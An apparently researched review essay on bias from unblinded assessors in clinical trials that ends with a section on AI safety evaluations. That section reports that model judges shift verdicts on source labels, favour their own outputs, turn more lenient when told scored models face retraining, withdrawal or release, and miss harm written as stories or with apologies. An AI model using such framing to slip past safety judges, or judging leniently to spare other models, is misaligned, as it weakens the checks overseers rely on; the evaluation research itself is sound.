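Attempts to measure the assessor's stake directly have been less successful. The 2012 review scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a proxy for how much they wanted the new treatment to succeed. The score did not predict the bias in that review (P = 0.60) or in the 2025 update (P = 0.99). Involvement may be a poor measure of preference. For example, a surgeon who invented an operation and a nurse who runs the follow-up clinic may both be heavily involved, but only the surgeon's reputation depends on the result.

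Moustgaard and colleagues found an ROR of 1.01 for unblinded assessors both in trials with an inactive control (placebo or no treatment) and in trials with an active one. An inactive control might also be expected to increase bias, because the assessor then has a clear favourite. The interval for the active-control trials is wide (0.64 to 1.55), so the bias could still differ between the two groups.

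In the 2025 update, bias was stronger in industry-funded trials (ROR 0.57, 0.37 to 0.88) and in non-drug trials (0.62). Both intervals include the overall ROR of 0.71, and examining several subgroups tends to produce some that stand out by chance. Both findings are plausible, since companies have money at stake and surgeons may judge their own work. But the two groups of trials may overlap, because companies also make devices and wrinkle fillers.

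The type of treatment may matter for patients too. Page and colleagues report that a lack of patient blinding exaggerated subjective outcomes by 0.67 standard deviations in non-drug trials. It did not exaggerate them in drug trials, where the difference was 0.04 standard deviations in the other direction. Patients may expect more from a procedure than from a tablet. A convincing sham procedure is also harder to arrange than a dummy pill, so the blinded groups may differ in other ways.

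The mix of treatments does not seem to explain why MetaBLIND found no average bias. About half of the trials in its analysis of assessor blinding tested something other than a drug. If the ROR were 0.62 in those trials and 1 in the drug trials, an equally weighted average would be about 0.79, below MetaBLIND's interval of 0.86 to 1.18.

Explicit scoring rules are a different kind of moderator because they can reduce the room for judgement. A rule that defines a healed wound as one with complete skin cover and no discharge would settle many borderline cases. Requiring several assessors to agree might also reduce bias. In the 2012 review, only one trial, of maggot therapy for leg ulcers, had unblinded assessors decide by consensus, and it showed no bias (ROR 1.06, 0.79 to 1.43). Hróbjartsson and colleagues note that chance or some other feature of the trial could explain this.

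### Why three overviews disagree

Three reviews have pooled the evidence on blinding and reached different conclusions. Page and colleagues (2016) concluded that bias appears greatest for subjective outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) described the effect as modest and most of the evidence as low certainty. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) reported substantial bias and rated the evidence on blinding assessors as high certainty.

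| Overview | Studies | ROR, unblinded assessors | ROR, unblinded patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page and colleagues | 24 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96), subjective yes-or-no outcomes | 0.51 (0.25 to 1.08), subjective outcomes, converted from −0.37 standard deviations |
| *The impact of blinding on trial results* | 47 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) in the main analysis; 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) within trials | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96), yes-or-no outcomes |
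| Wang and colleagues | 41 | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93), subjective outcomes | 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48), patient-reported outcomes |

Much of the disagreement about assessors comes from which studies each review pooled. Page and colleagues' 0.64 is from the 2012 review alone. The 0.86 in the 2023 overview combines three studies. One of them, *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, covers cancer trials with no control arm, so it cannot show how much an assessor distorts a comparison between two arms.

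The ratings of certainty also address different questions. The 2023 overview rated how certain it is that a lack of blinding changes the odds ratio by at least 10%. It notes that the evidence on double blinding, assessor blinding and patient blinding would have been rated moderate instead of low if the question had been only whether there is any effect. The overview also marked down most of the studies for confounding. In its analysis of assessor blinding and yes-or-no outcomes, only MetaBLIND had an adjusted estimate, with an ROR of 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22).

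Wang and colleagues' high certainty is reasonable for the claim that knowing the treatment can sway assessors, but too generous for the size of the bias in ordinary trials. Although they surveyed 41 studies, their figure for patient-reported outcomes has a much narrower base. Converting the 0.56 standard deviations from Hróbjartsson and colleagues' review of 12 trials gives e^(−0.56 × 1.814), or 0.36, and the ends of that review's interval (0.41 to 0.71) become 0.48 and 0.28. All three match Wang and colleagues' result to two decimal places, so the 0.36 is almost certainly the same small review on a different scale and should not count as a second piece of evidence. Page and colleagues combined that review with the osteoarthritis study, which found a smaller exaggeration of 0.15 standard deviations, so their estimate is closer to 1 and much less certain.

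None of the overviews establishes whether subjectivity is the moderator. Wang and colleagues are uncertain how blinding patients or assessors affects other kinds of outcome. In the 2023 overview, restricting the analyses to subjective outcomes gave similar results. This is weak evidence against subjectivity as the moderator, because many of the studies may have covered mainly subjective outcomes already.

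### How current guidance treats blinding

Reviewers have to judge unblinded trials despite this uncertainty. Many use GRADE, a system for rating how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. A simplified version, Core GRADE, appeared in 2025. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accepts the traditional distinction between subjective and objective outcomes. It advises that unblinded assessors pose a higher risk of bias for subjective outcomes, and that blinding assessors is irrelevant for death from any cause.

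This advice makes sense for deaths, because an assessor has little room to misjudge them, but it goes further than the data for the outcomes in between. Guyatt and colleagues support the distinction with a survey of meta-epidemiological studies, apparently the one by Wang and colleagues, but that survey found the effect on non-subjective outcomes uncertain.

Under the guidance, an unblinded trial can be biased even when the outcome is death, if staff could have given one arm more of some other effective treatment. Guyatt and colleagues would probably lower their confidence in an unblinded result on deaths in heart failure, where many such treatments exist, but probably not in multiple sclerosis, where no additional treatment has been shown to affect survival.

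Core GRADE also tells reviewers to check whether the suspected bias shows in the results. If trials at low risk of bias carry at least 35% to 45% of the weight, reviewers compare their results with those of the other trials. If the results are similar, reviewers use all the trials and do not lower their confidence. If the results differ substantially, they use only the trials at low risk. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, for example, hospital stays were 4.4 days shorter with steroids in the trials at high risk of bias and 1.0 day shorter in those at low risk.

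This check has the same weaknesses as other comparisons between trials, on a smaller scale. A handful of trials can agree by chance, or because confounding hides a bias. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical tests often lack power when there are few trials.

Reviewers may also leave their rating unchanged if correcting for the likely bias would only strengthen the conclusion. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of primaquine, a malaria drug that showed no increase in side effects in unblinded trials. They reason that doctors who knew a patient was taking an extra drug would have blamed it for more symptoms, so the true rate of side effects should be no higher than the recorded one. The study of medication harms casts some doubt on that reasoning. If its odds ratios compare harm with the drug to harm without it, as seems natural, an ROR of 0.68 means that unblinded trials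 tend to find less harm than blinded ones.

The 2023 overview *The impact of blinding on trial results* argues that reviewers may need to rate almost all unblinded trials as high risk, because nobody can yet tell which ones are biased. This stricter policy would avoid relying on an unproven moderator, but it would penalise many sound results, including counts of deaths in trials where staff had little opportunity to treat the arms differently.

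## Hard endpoints distorted by lack of blinding

Lack of blinding can distort even blood pressure results, which seem objective because a machine produces the number. Renal denervation is a treatment for high blood pressure in which a doctor passes a catheter into the arteries that supply the kidneys and uses radiofrequency energy to destroy nearby nerves that help keep blood pressure high. It lowered blood pressure by 33 mm Hg (millimetres of mercury) more than ordinary care in an unblinded trial, but by only 2 mm Hg more than a sham procedure in a blinded one.

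### Blood pressure after renal denervation

The unblinded trial, SYMPLICITY HTN-2, enrolled 106 patients whose systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) was at least 160 mm Hg, or 150 with type 2 diabetes, despite taking three or more blood pressure drugs. *Renal sympathetic denervation in patients with treatment-resistant hypertension (The Symplicity HTN-2 Trial)* (2010) reports that all patients were to continue their drugs and about half also had denervation. *A Controlled Trial of Renal Denervation for Resistant Hypertension* (Bhatt, Kandzari and colleagues, 2014) describes the blinded trial, SYMPLICITY HTN-3, which assigned 535 patients to denervation or to a sham procedure in which doctors only took X-ray images of the kidney arteries. Neither the patients nor the staff who measured their blood pressure knew which procedure each patient had received, and a questionnaire suggested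 that the patients remained blinded.

Some patients in both trials also wore an automatic monitor for 24 hours. *Renal Denervation after Symplicity HTN-3* (Persu, Jin and colleagues, 2014) gives the results for the 45 who did so in HTN-2.

| Change in systolic pressure at six months (mm Hg) | HTN-2, unblinded | HTN-3, blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic reading, denervation | −32 | −14.1 |
| Clinic reading, control | +1 | −11.7 |
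| Clinic reading, difference between arms | −33 | −2.4 |
| 24-hour monitor, denervation | −11 | −6.8 |
| 24-hour monitor, control | −3 | −4.8 |
| 24-hour monitor, difference between arms | −8 | −2.0 |

The two clinic results differ by about 31 mm Hg, with a rough interval of 21 to 40, so chance does not explain the gap. About 18 mm Hg of that difference comes from the denervation arms and 13 from the control arms.

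Regression to the mean explains little of this. Both trials selected patients for high readings, and people selected that way tend to have lower readings next time, whatever their treatment. But this should happen equally in both arms of a randomised trial. *Regression to the Mean in SYMPLICITY HTN-3* found it in both arms of the blinded trial, with a negligible effect on the difference between them.

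Persu and colleagues find it suspicious that the HTN-2 controls did not improve, since control patients in three similar trials improved by 8, 9 and 14 mm Hg. They regard blinding as the only credible explanation for the contrast with HTN-3, which seems too strong. *The effect of catheter-based sham renal denervation in hypertension* lists falls in clinic blood pressure of 2.6 to 11.7 mm Hg across seven sham arms, with the largest in HTN-3. The rough interval for the HTN-2 controls runs from a fall of 5 to a rise of 7 mm Hg, so their result is compatible with the smaller falls in that list. The 32 mm Hg fall after denervation in HTN-2 is harder to explain.

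Staff who knew the treatment may have measured blood pressure differently in the two arms. Persu and colleagues suggest that staff may have varied how long patients rested beforehand, or how many readings they took. If a patient's readings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 mm Hg, the lower of two readings will be, on average, about 5.6 mm Hg below the patient's mean, and the higher will be as far above it. A nurse who records the lower reading for treated patients and the higher for controls will therefore make a useless treatment appear to lower blood pressure by about 11 mm Hg, although every recorded number is a correct reading. In MetaBLIND, which allowed for such problems, Moustgaard and colleagues grouped blood pressure with measures such as lung function, and included 11 of that group's 12 meta-analyses in their analysis of subjective outcomes.

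The 24-hour monitors provide some evidence that the clinic readings in HTN-2 were misleading. Persu and colleagues note that in drug trials the fall in blood pressure on a monitor is typically 60% to 70% of the fall in the clinic. A clinic difference of 33 mm Hg should therefore have meant a monitor difference of about 20 to 23 mm Hg, but the monitor difference was 8 mm Hg. Biased readings could produce this pattern, but so could patients feeling calmer in the clinic because they knew they had been treated. The comparison is imprecise because fewer than half of the patients wore a monitor.

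Changes in behaviour could have altered patients' true blood pressure. This is performance bias, and a monitor would record the change too. Bhatt and colleagues note that more than half of patients with resistant hypertension do not take their drugs as prescribed. Extra attention after denervation may have improved adherence in the treated arm, while controls may have skipped tablets to qualify for denervation once the six months were over. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reports that the fall after denervation was still 31 mm Hg when the investigators excluded patients whose medication had increased. New prescriptions therefore explain little of the fall, but patients could still have taken their existing drugs more reliably.

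*Renal sympathetic denervation for treatment of drug-resistant hypertension* (2012) reports that systolic pressure fell from 190 to 166 mm Hg in the controls who later chose denervation, and presents this as confirmation of the original result. This does not settle the question, because their pressure before the procedure was 12 mm Hg above the average for all controls at the start of the trial. These may have been the patients with the highest readings, or some may have stopped taking their tablets. In either case, their pressure would probably have fallen without denervation.

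Finally, the trials differed in their patients and procedures. HTN-3's patients were heavier, and a quarter were of African descent, compared with very few in HTN-2. The HTN-3 doctors used a newer catheter, and most were performing their first denervations. *Renal Denervation as a Complementary Treatment Option for Uncontrolled Arterial Hypertension* also attributes HTN-3's result to incomplete nerve destruction and to medication changes in 39% of patients.

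HTN-3 may therefore have underestimated a real effect. *Catheter-Based Renal Denervation in Uncontrolled and Resistant Hypertension* (Skalidis, Koliastasis et al., 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 13 sham-controlled trials with 2,478 patients, in which denervation lowered clinic systolic pressure by 6.6 mm Hg (3.6 to 9.7) more than the sham did. US regulators approved two denervation systems in 2023. The treatment works, but its benefit in blinded trials is about a fifth of the 33 mm Hg in HTN-2. Some of the 26 mm Hg gap may reflect differences between patients, since several later trials tested people who were taking no drugs. Most of it is probably bias, though it is impossible to tell from the data how much came from measurement and how much from behaviour.

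### Which deaths count as cancer deaths

Trials of cancer screening usually count deaths from the cancer that the screening looks for. A doctor has to decide what caused each death, often for an elderly patient with several illnesses. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Research Examines the Value of Cancer Screening* (2002) describes two errors that Black, Haggstrom and Welch identified:

- Sticky-diagnosis bias: screening finds a cancer, and a doctor later blames it for a death that had another cause. This makes screening look worse.
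- Slippery-linkage bias: a patient dies from the screening or the treatment that follows, for example from a heart attack during an invasive test, and the doctor records only the heart attack. This makes screening look better.

Black and colleagues compared deaths from the target cancer with deaths from all causes in 12 randomised trials. In five, the two measures pointed in opposite directions. According to MDedge's *Do disease-specific mortality effects correlate with all-cause mortality effects in cancer screening*, three of the five found a statistically significant reduction in deaths from the target cancer, while deaths from all causes were unchanged or higher. Black and colleagues attributed the conflicts to the two biases and thought slippery linkage had the larger effect.

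Chance could produce almost as many conflicts. Suppose each arm of a trial has 50,000 people, and screening cuts deaths from the target cancer from 250 to 200. About 5,000 people in each arm die of other causes. The difference between these two counts has a standard deviation of about 100, twice the number of deaths that screening prevented. Total deaths would be higher in the screened arm about 31% of the time, even if doctors recorded every cause correctly. About four in 12 such trials would conflict.

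A better test is whether screening increases deaths from causes other than the target cancer, as it should if slippery linkage is common. Lei, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, pooled 17 screening trials with 1.3 million participants and found an increase of only 0.2% in these deaths. The ASCO Post's *Noncancer-Related Mortality in RCTs With Targeted Screening* gives the interval as −0.5% to 0.9%.

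This is reassuring, but in the invented trial an increase of 0.9% would still mean 45 extra deaths, almost as many as the 50 that screening prevented. Sticky diagnosis could also hide slippery linkage, because it removes deaths from the "other causes" column and so offsets those that slippery linkage adds.

Errors in recording the cause of death are common enough to matter. *Contemporary accuracy of death certificates for coding prostate cancer* compared British death certificates with the decisions of a blinded committee. The certificates listed another cause for 9% of the deaths that the committee attributed to prostate cancer. The committee disagreed with 8% of the certificates that listed prostate cancer as the cause, and with 22% when the patient had died within a year of diagnosis. Screening changes who is diagnosed and when, so these error rates could easily differ between the arms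 of a screening trial.

Trialists can hide each participant's trial arm from the endpoint committee, and *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death* recommends this to avoid unequal errors between arms. But the medical record may still contain information that screening has altered. *Verification of the cause of death in the trial of early detection* notes that blinded reviewers in two breast screening trials, one in New York and one in Sweden, considered how advanced the cancer was at diagnosis. Screening finds cancers earlier, so reviewers might be less likely to attribute a screened woman's death to the cancer, even without knowing she had been screened.

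### Admissions and repeat procedures

Hospital admissions are easy to count accurately, but a doctor who knows which treatment a patient is receiving may influence how many occur. Suppose a drug does nothing, and that in each arm of 100 patients, 10 clearly need readmission and 10 are borderline. A doctor who trusts the drug sends home five of the borderline patients who are taking it, but admits all the borderline controls. The trial records 15 admissions in the drug arm and 20 in the control arm, an odds ratio of 0.71. A blinded committee that checked the hospital records would confirm all 35 admissions, so its review would not correct the bias.

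MetaBLIND found no such bias on average (ROR 1.01, 0.84 to 1.19). However, 133 of the 173 trials behind this figure measured resource use, which includes costs, length of stay and the number of procedures. The figure is therefore weak evidence about readmissions or repeat operations in particular. Biases in opposite directions may also cancel out in the average, because a doctor might watch patients on a new drug more closely and admit more of them. The estimated extra variation between unblinded trials was small (κ = 0.06), but its interval extends to 0.30. At that value, the RORs of individual trials would mostly range from about 0.56 to 1.8 even if the average were exactly 1.

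Another denervation trial, SPYRAL HTN-ON MED, shows how strongly patients' knowledge of their treatment can affect their decisions. Skalidis and colleagues report that 74% of the sham patients chose to have the real procedure after learning at six months that they had not had it. Yet the trial's main comparison at that point had found no significant difference in 24-hour blood pressure. A count of later denervations would have been accurate, but using it as an outcome would have made early denervation look hugely beneficial. Nobody used it that way, so this case does not contradict MetaBLIND's average. It does show why an average near 1 gives little reassurance about a trial in which one arm has an obvious reason to seek a procedure.

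Decisions can be informative when the people making them are blinded. In RADIANCE-HTN TRIO, a trial of ultrasound denervation, doctors adjusted patients' drugs without knowing who had received the sham. After six months, daytime blood pressure was similar in the two arms, but 40% of denervation patients were taking an aldosterone antagonist (an add-on blood pressure drug), compared with 61% of sham patients. Because the doctors were blinded, this difference more plausibly reflects a real effect of denervation than their expectations.

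### When patients leave one arm

Patients who know they missed the new treatment have a reason to leave, and unblinded controls in the trials of complementary medicine did drop out more often than treated patients. The effect on the result depends on who leaves. Suppose a drug is useless, and 100 of 1,000 patients die in each arm. If 200 controls leave and researchers lose track of them, the recorded death rate in the control arm could move either way:

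| Controls who leave | Deaths among the 200 | Recorded death rate, controls | Recorded death rate, drug | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker than average | 40 | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | 10% | 1.33 |
| Typical | 20 | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10% | 1.00 |
| Healthier than average | 10 | 90 of 800 (11.3%) | 10% | 0.89 |

When patients leave a trial, researchers can often still find out whether they died by searching official registers, but they cannot measure blood pressure unless the patients turn up.

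Dropout does not explain the six-month result of HTN-2, because each arm lost only three patients. Later comparisons are less reliable because controls could then have denervation. The American College of Cardiology's *Renal Sympathetic Denervation for Treatment of Drug-Resistant Hypertension* (2013) reports that 35 did, which left at most 19 of the original 54 as an untreated comparison. HTN-3 has a similar problem after six months. The gap between its arms widened and was statistically significant at one, two and three years, but Skalidis and colleagues caution that a delayed benefit cannot be separated from changes in medication after the unblinding.

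### The cost of using only hard endpoints

Death from any cause avoids disputes about measurement and attribution but is often too rare to be useful. Only three patients in HTN-3 died within six months, two after denervation and one after the sham procedure. Fifteen years after the first trials, Skalidis and colleagues still list a reduction in cardiovascular events as something researchers need to demonstrate.

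In screening trials, few of the many deaths are from the target cancer. *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials* gives this as the reason such trials have very little power to detect a change in total deaths. The invented trial above would need about 23 times as many people, or more than a million in each arm, to detect the 50 lives saved as reliably in total deaths as in cancer deaths. Some misclassification of causes of death may be worth accepting. *Outcome measures in clinical trials of treatments for acute severe haemorrhage* argues that when a trial is blinded, deaths from the relevant cause usually give more power than all deaths, even if doctors get some of the causes wrong.

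Waiting for deaths also takes years. *Cancer Stage Compared With Mortality as End Points in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Feng and Robbins) examined 41 screening trials to see whether advanced cancers could replace cancer deaths as a faster endpoint. They can do so only if they predict deaths, and a reduction in advanced cancers does not guarantee a reduction in deaths.

Many treatments are meant to do something other than prolong life. Patients take a painkiller to reduce pain, for example, and only they can report whether it works. Counting deaths instead of using patients' ratings would remove the detection bias, but it would no longer measure whether the drug relieves pain.

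## Human raters and model judges in AI safety evaluations

Deciding whether an AI system's response is harmful often takes judgement, as a doctor's rating does in medicine. A typical safety evaluation sends the same risky requests to each system. A person or a model judge then checks each response against a rubric and labels it harmful or harmless. A system's score is the share of its responses labelled harmful. When the requests are attempts to get past a system's safeguards, researchers call this share the attack success rate.

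The systems are the arms of the comparison, and a judge is unblinded if it knows which system wrote a response.

### Where judgement enters

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge's verdict on a response from the verdict that a correct application of the success criteria would give. Evaluators want to know the correct verdict but observe only the judge's. Few studies define harm precisely enough to determine when the judge is wrong.

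It can be unclear whether a request is harmful. One collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. The collection also has ten requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them, and they considered seven borderline and two harmless. For a system that complies with all ten, the share of cases open to judgement (g) could be as high as 0.7.

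The rule for counting successes can also differ between arms. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. For the first score, a request effectively counted as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second score used a single response per request. Under the first rule, a request that draws a harmful response 1% of the time would succeed 98% of the time. Blinding the judge would not correct this difference, because the two scores measure different outcomes.

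An explicit scoring rule can leave less room for judgement, but model judges may not follow it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information in their instructions, but were unlikely to change a verdict when given a definition of safety that differed from their own. An evaluator who writes an unusual rubric may therefore get verdicts based on the judge's usual standard.

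### Source labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of blinding better with a model judge than with a pair of doctors, who may differ in skill or in what they see. They can run the model on the same text twice, once with a label and once without, and nothing carries over from the first run to the second. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in the scores must come from the label.

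Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. The models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, which gave 192,000 ratings. In one condition the researchers named no source, and in the others they attributed the statement to a person, a person of a given nationality, or a language model, regardless of its actual source.

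When no source was given, average agreement was mostly above 90%, whichever model had written the statement. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6% overall and 24% on international politics. It gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China".

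These ratings measure agreement with an opinion, and a judge could disagree with a statement without considering it harmful, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about safety verdicts. The experiment does show that judges who agree closely when blinded can still be influenced by a label.

Other labels have similar effects. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges most preferred answers labelled as an expert's, then an ordinary person's, a language model's and an unknown author's, in that order. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled texts as dating from 2025 or 1950. On one dataset, swapping the dates changed 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts in favour of the text labelled as newer, but only 4% of Gemini's. In both studies the judges almost never mentioned the label when explaining their verdicts, so reading the explanations would probably not reveal the bias.

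### Self-preference

A judge may also score responses from its own model, or a related one, too generously. This matters when a developer uses its own model to compare its systems with a competitor's. But a model may rate its own answers highly because they are good.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations with a task that involved no writing. Each of ten recent models chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and did this 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because every model chose from the same sentences, no selection carried its model's writing style.

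Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than the other judges' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After adjustment for selection quality and each judge's severity, the average self-preference was 0.003 points (−0.05 to 0.06).

That figure excludes two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores. With all ten judges, the estimate was 0.18 points (0.13 to 0.23). When Chae and colleagues fitted a model that let self-preference vary by judge, the average for all ten was no longer significant. The standard deviation between judges was large, at 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the quality they were scoring, so some judges probably favoured their own selections while others marked them down.

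Chae and colleagues next paired each judge's own selections with selections from another model that the judge had scored almost equally. They presented each selection to the judge once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false.

| True source of the selection | Average score, labelled as the judge's own | Average score, labelled as another model's |
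|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted the score by about 0.4 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. On average, scores were higher with the "own" label than with no label, and lower with the other label, so a labelled comparison between a judge's own system and a competitor's would be biased in both arms.

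By contrast, Germani and Spitale found that telling a model it had written a statement lowered agreement in three of the four models, compared with giving no source. The studies used different models and tasks, and a political opinion may call for more caution than a story idea. The direction of a label's effect is therefore hard to predict, so removing the label is safer than correcting for it.

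In real evaluations, judges are more likely to see a system's name than the label "another language model". Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which three commercial model judges scored blog posts. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so scores can depend on a model's reputation as well as the judge's relation to it.

Quality cannot explain every case of self-preference. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that on research tasks, models preferred their own output to better human work. By Epoch's standards, this preference was an error. The models may have recognised their own work or judged it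 by the same tastes that produced it. Hiding the author's name would prevent only errors that depend on the name.

Using more capable models as judges may not reduce self-preference. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that the more advanced ones were no less prone to it.

### Judges that know what their verdict will lead to

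An assessor can also have a stake in the result. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model's verdicts change when its instructions state what will happen to the models it scores. They had three open-weight models label each of 1,520 responses safe or unsafe. The baseline instructions mentioned no consequences. The instructions in the other three conditions each stated one: low-scoring models would be retrained, models with low safety scores would be permanently withdrawn, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

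The largest shift on the study's two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, was in DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on borderline harmful responses. It labeled 33.1% of them unsafe at baseline and 23.3% when told that a high score would lead to the model's release. Gupta and colleagues had expected that message to make judges stricter, since releasing an unsafe model could harm many people. Because this shift was the largest of many, chance probably exaggerated it.

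Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points towards leniency across HarmBench and WildGuard. Their detailed results show a smaller effect, averaging 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard. They also count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but this includes comparisons with no change. In the detailed results, 46 became more lenient, 10 did not change and 16 became stricter.

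Averaging these results over the three judges and three messages shows which responses were most affected:

| Type of response | Change in share called unsafe, HarmBench (points) | Change in share called unsafe, WildGuard (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Clearly safe answer | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Borderline harmful answer | −5.9 | −1.3 |
| Overtly harmful answer | −2.2 | −0.8 |

On both benchmarks, verdicts on borderline answers changed most, as the theory predicts if bias requires both room for judgement and a reason to favour one verdict. The refusals are weak evidence because judges called almost none of them unsafe at baseline, so the share could hardly fall. The overtly harmful answers are more informative because judges initially called 69% to 96% of them unsafe, so the share could have fallen substantially. The comparison tests the link between subjectivity and bias more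 directly than most in medicine, because the same judges saw the same messages for every type of response. However, it covers only three judges, none of them among the leading models of 2026.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these reasoning texts for words connected with retraining, withdrawal or release and found no mention of the consequences. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase, but the result is consistent with the source label studies.

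Such leniency is most dangerous when the consequences affect only one arm, for example when a new model awaiting release is compared with a competitor already on sale. Gupta and colleagues did not test such a comparison.

### Apologies, stories and other differences in style

Responses from different systems still differ in style when the systems' names are hidden. Safety training can teach a model to apologise, warn and offer other help. If a judge treats such wording as a sign of safety, its errors will differ between the two arms even if it is blinded to which system it is scoring.

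*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 model judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 safety-related requests. In the first test, each judge compared a response with a copy that differed only in having an apology at the start. The correct verdict was a tie, because the harmful content was the same. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the share of comparisons the apologetic copy won exceeded the share it lost by 97 percentage points. For eight other judges, the difference was between 39 and 83 points. Command R Plus was almost unaffected (−2), and Command R preferred the response without the apology (−49).

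In the second test, which was closer to a real evaluation, judges compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added an apology to every response from one of them. This raised that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. The effect was smaller than in the first test because the two responses now differed in content as well. It may be smaller still in a real evaluation, since few systems apologise in every answer while their competitors never do. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

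The order of the two responses had an even larger effect, changing win rates by up to 29 points. This is easier to fix, because an evaluator can show every pair in both orders and average the verdicts. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of apologies, because they appear in the same system's responses in either order.

The model judges that agreed most often with human annotators were not necessarily the most reliable. Judges agreed with the majority of three trained annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. Larger models usually agreed more often, but they were not consistently less sensitive to superficial wording. If most of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with the annotators just by looking for apologies.

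Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. The best jury had three members, chosen partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. It was more robust than the individual judges, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected its verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, instead of which response is safer.

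Tone affects model judges even when a response contains no apology. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in other styles while preserving their meaning. A human annotator labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels. For the versions written as stories, the annotator's labels all matched the originals. Four widely used safety judges were less consistent.

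The first two columns of figures below are Eiras and colleagues' error rates. The last two apply those rates to two invented systems. 20% of each system's responses are harmful, but one system writes in the original style and the other writes in the style of a story.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original → story | Harmless responses called harmful, original → story | Reported harm rate, original style | Reported harm rate, story style |
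|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 35% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 18% | 9% |
| WildGuard's judge | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 29% | 22% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 29% | 34% |

Although the two systems are equally harmful, three judges would rate the storytelling system as safer, and the fourth, LLaMA Guard, would rate it as more harmful. LLaMA Guard's opposite result is uncertain because each error rate is based on 50 responses and its verdicts changed on only a few of them. The result for HarmBench's judge is more certain, since it missed 12 more harmful responses when they were written as stories.

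Chouldechova and colleagues cite cases in which real systems had this effect on judges. One team found that two of its judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error when judging other models. Another found that attack success rates fell as responses grew longer, which could reflect changes in the judge's errors rather than in safety.

### Two equally harmful systems with different scores

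Suppose two systems, A and B, each produce 1,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. B is a version of A whose latest safety training changed its tone but not how often it causes harm. The judge sees no labels. Its specificity is 0.95 for both systems, so it wrongly calls 40 of each system's 800 harmless responses harmful. Its sensitivity is 0.90 for A but only 0.70 for B, because B's gentler wording hides some of the harm.

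- For A, the judge catches 180 harmful responses and adds 40 false alarms, a reported rate of 22%.
- For B, it catches 140 and adds 40 false alarms, a reported rate of 18%.

The training appears to have cut harmful responses by almost a fifth. The odds ratio is (180/820) ÷ (220/780) = 0.78, but the true value is 1. The difference of 4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 7.5, so it would be statistically significant at the conventional level. The judge correctly classifies 94% of A's responses and 90% of B's, so its overall accuracy would look respectable if reported alone.

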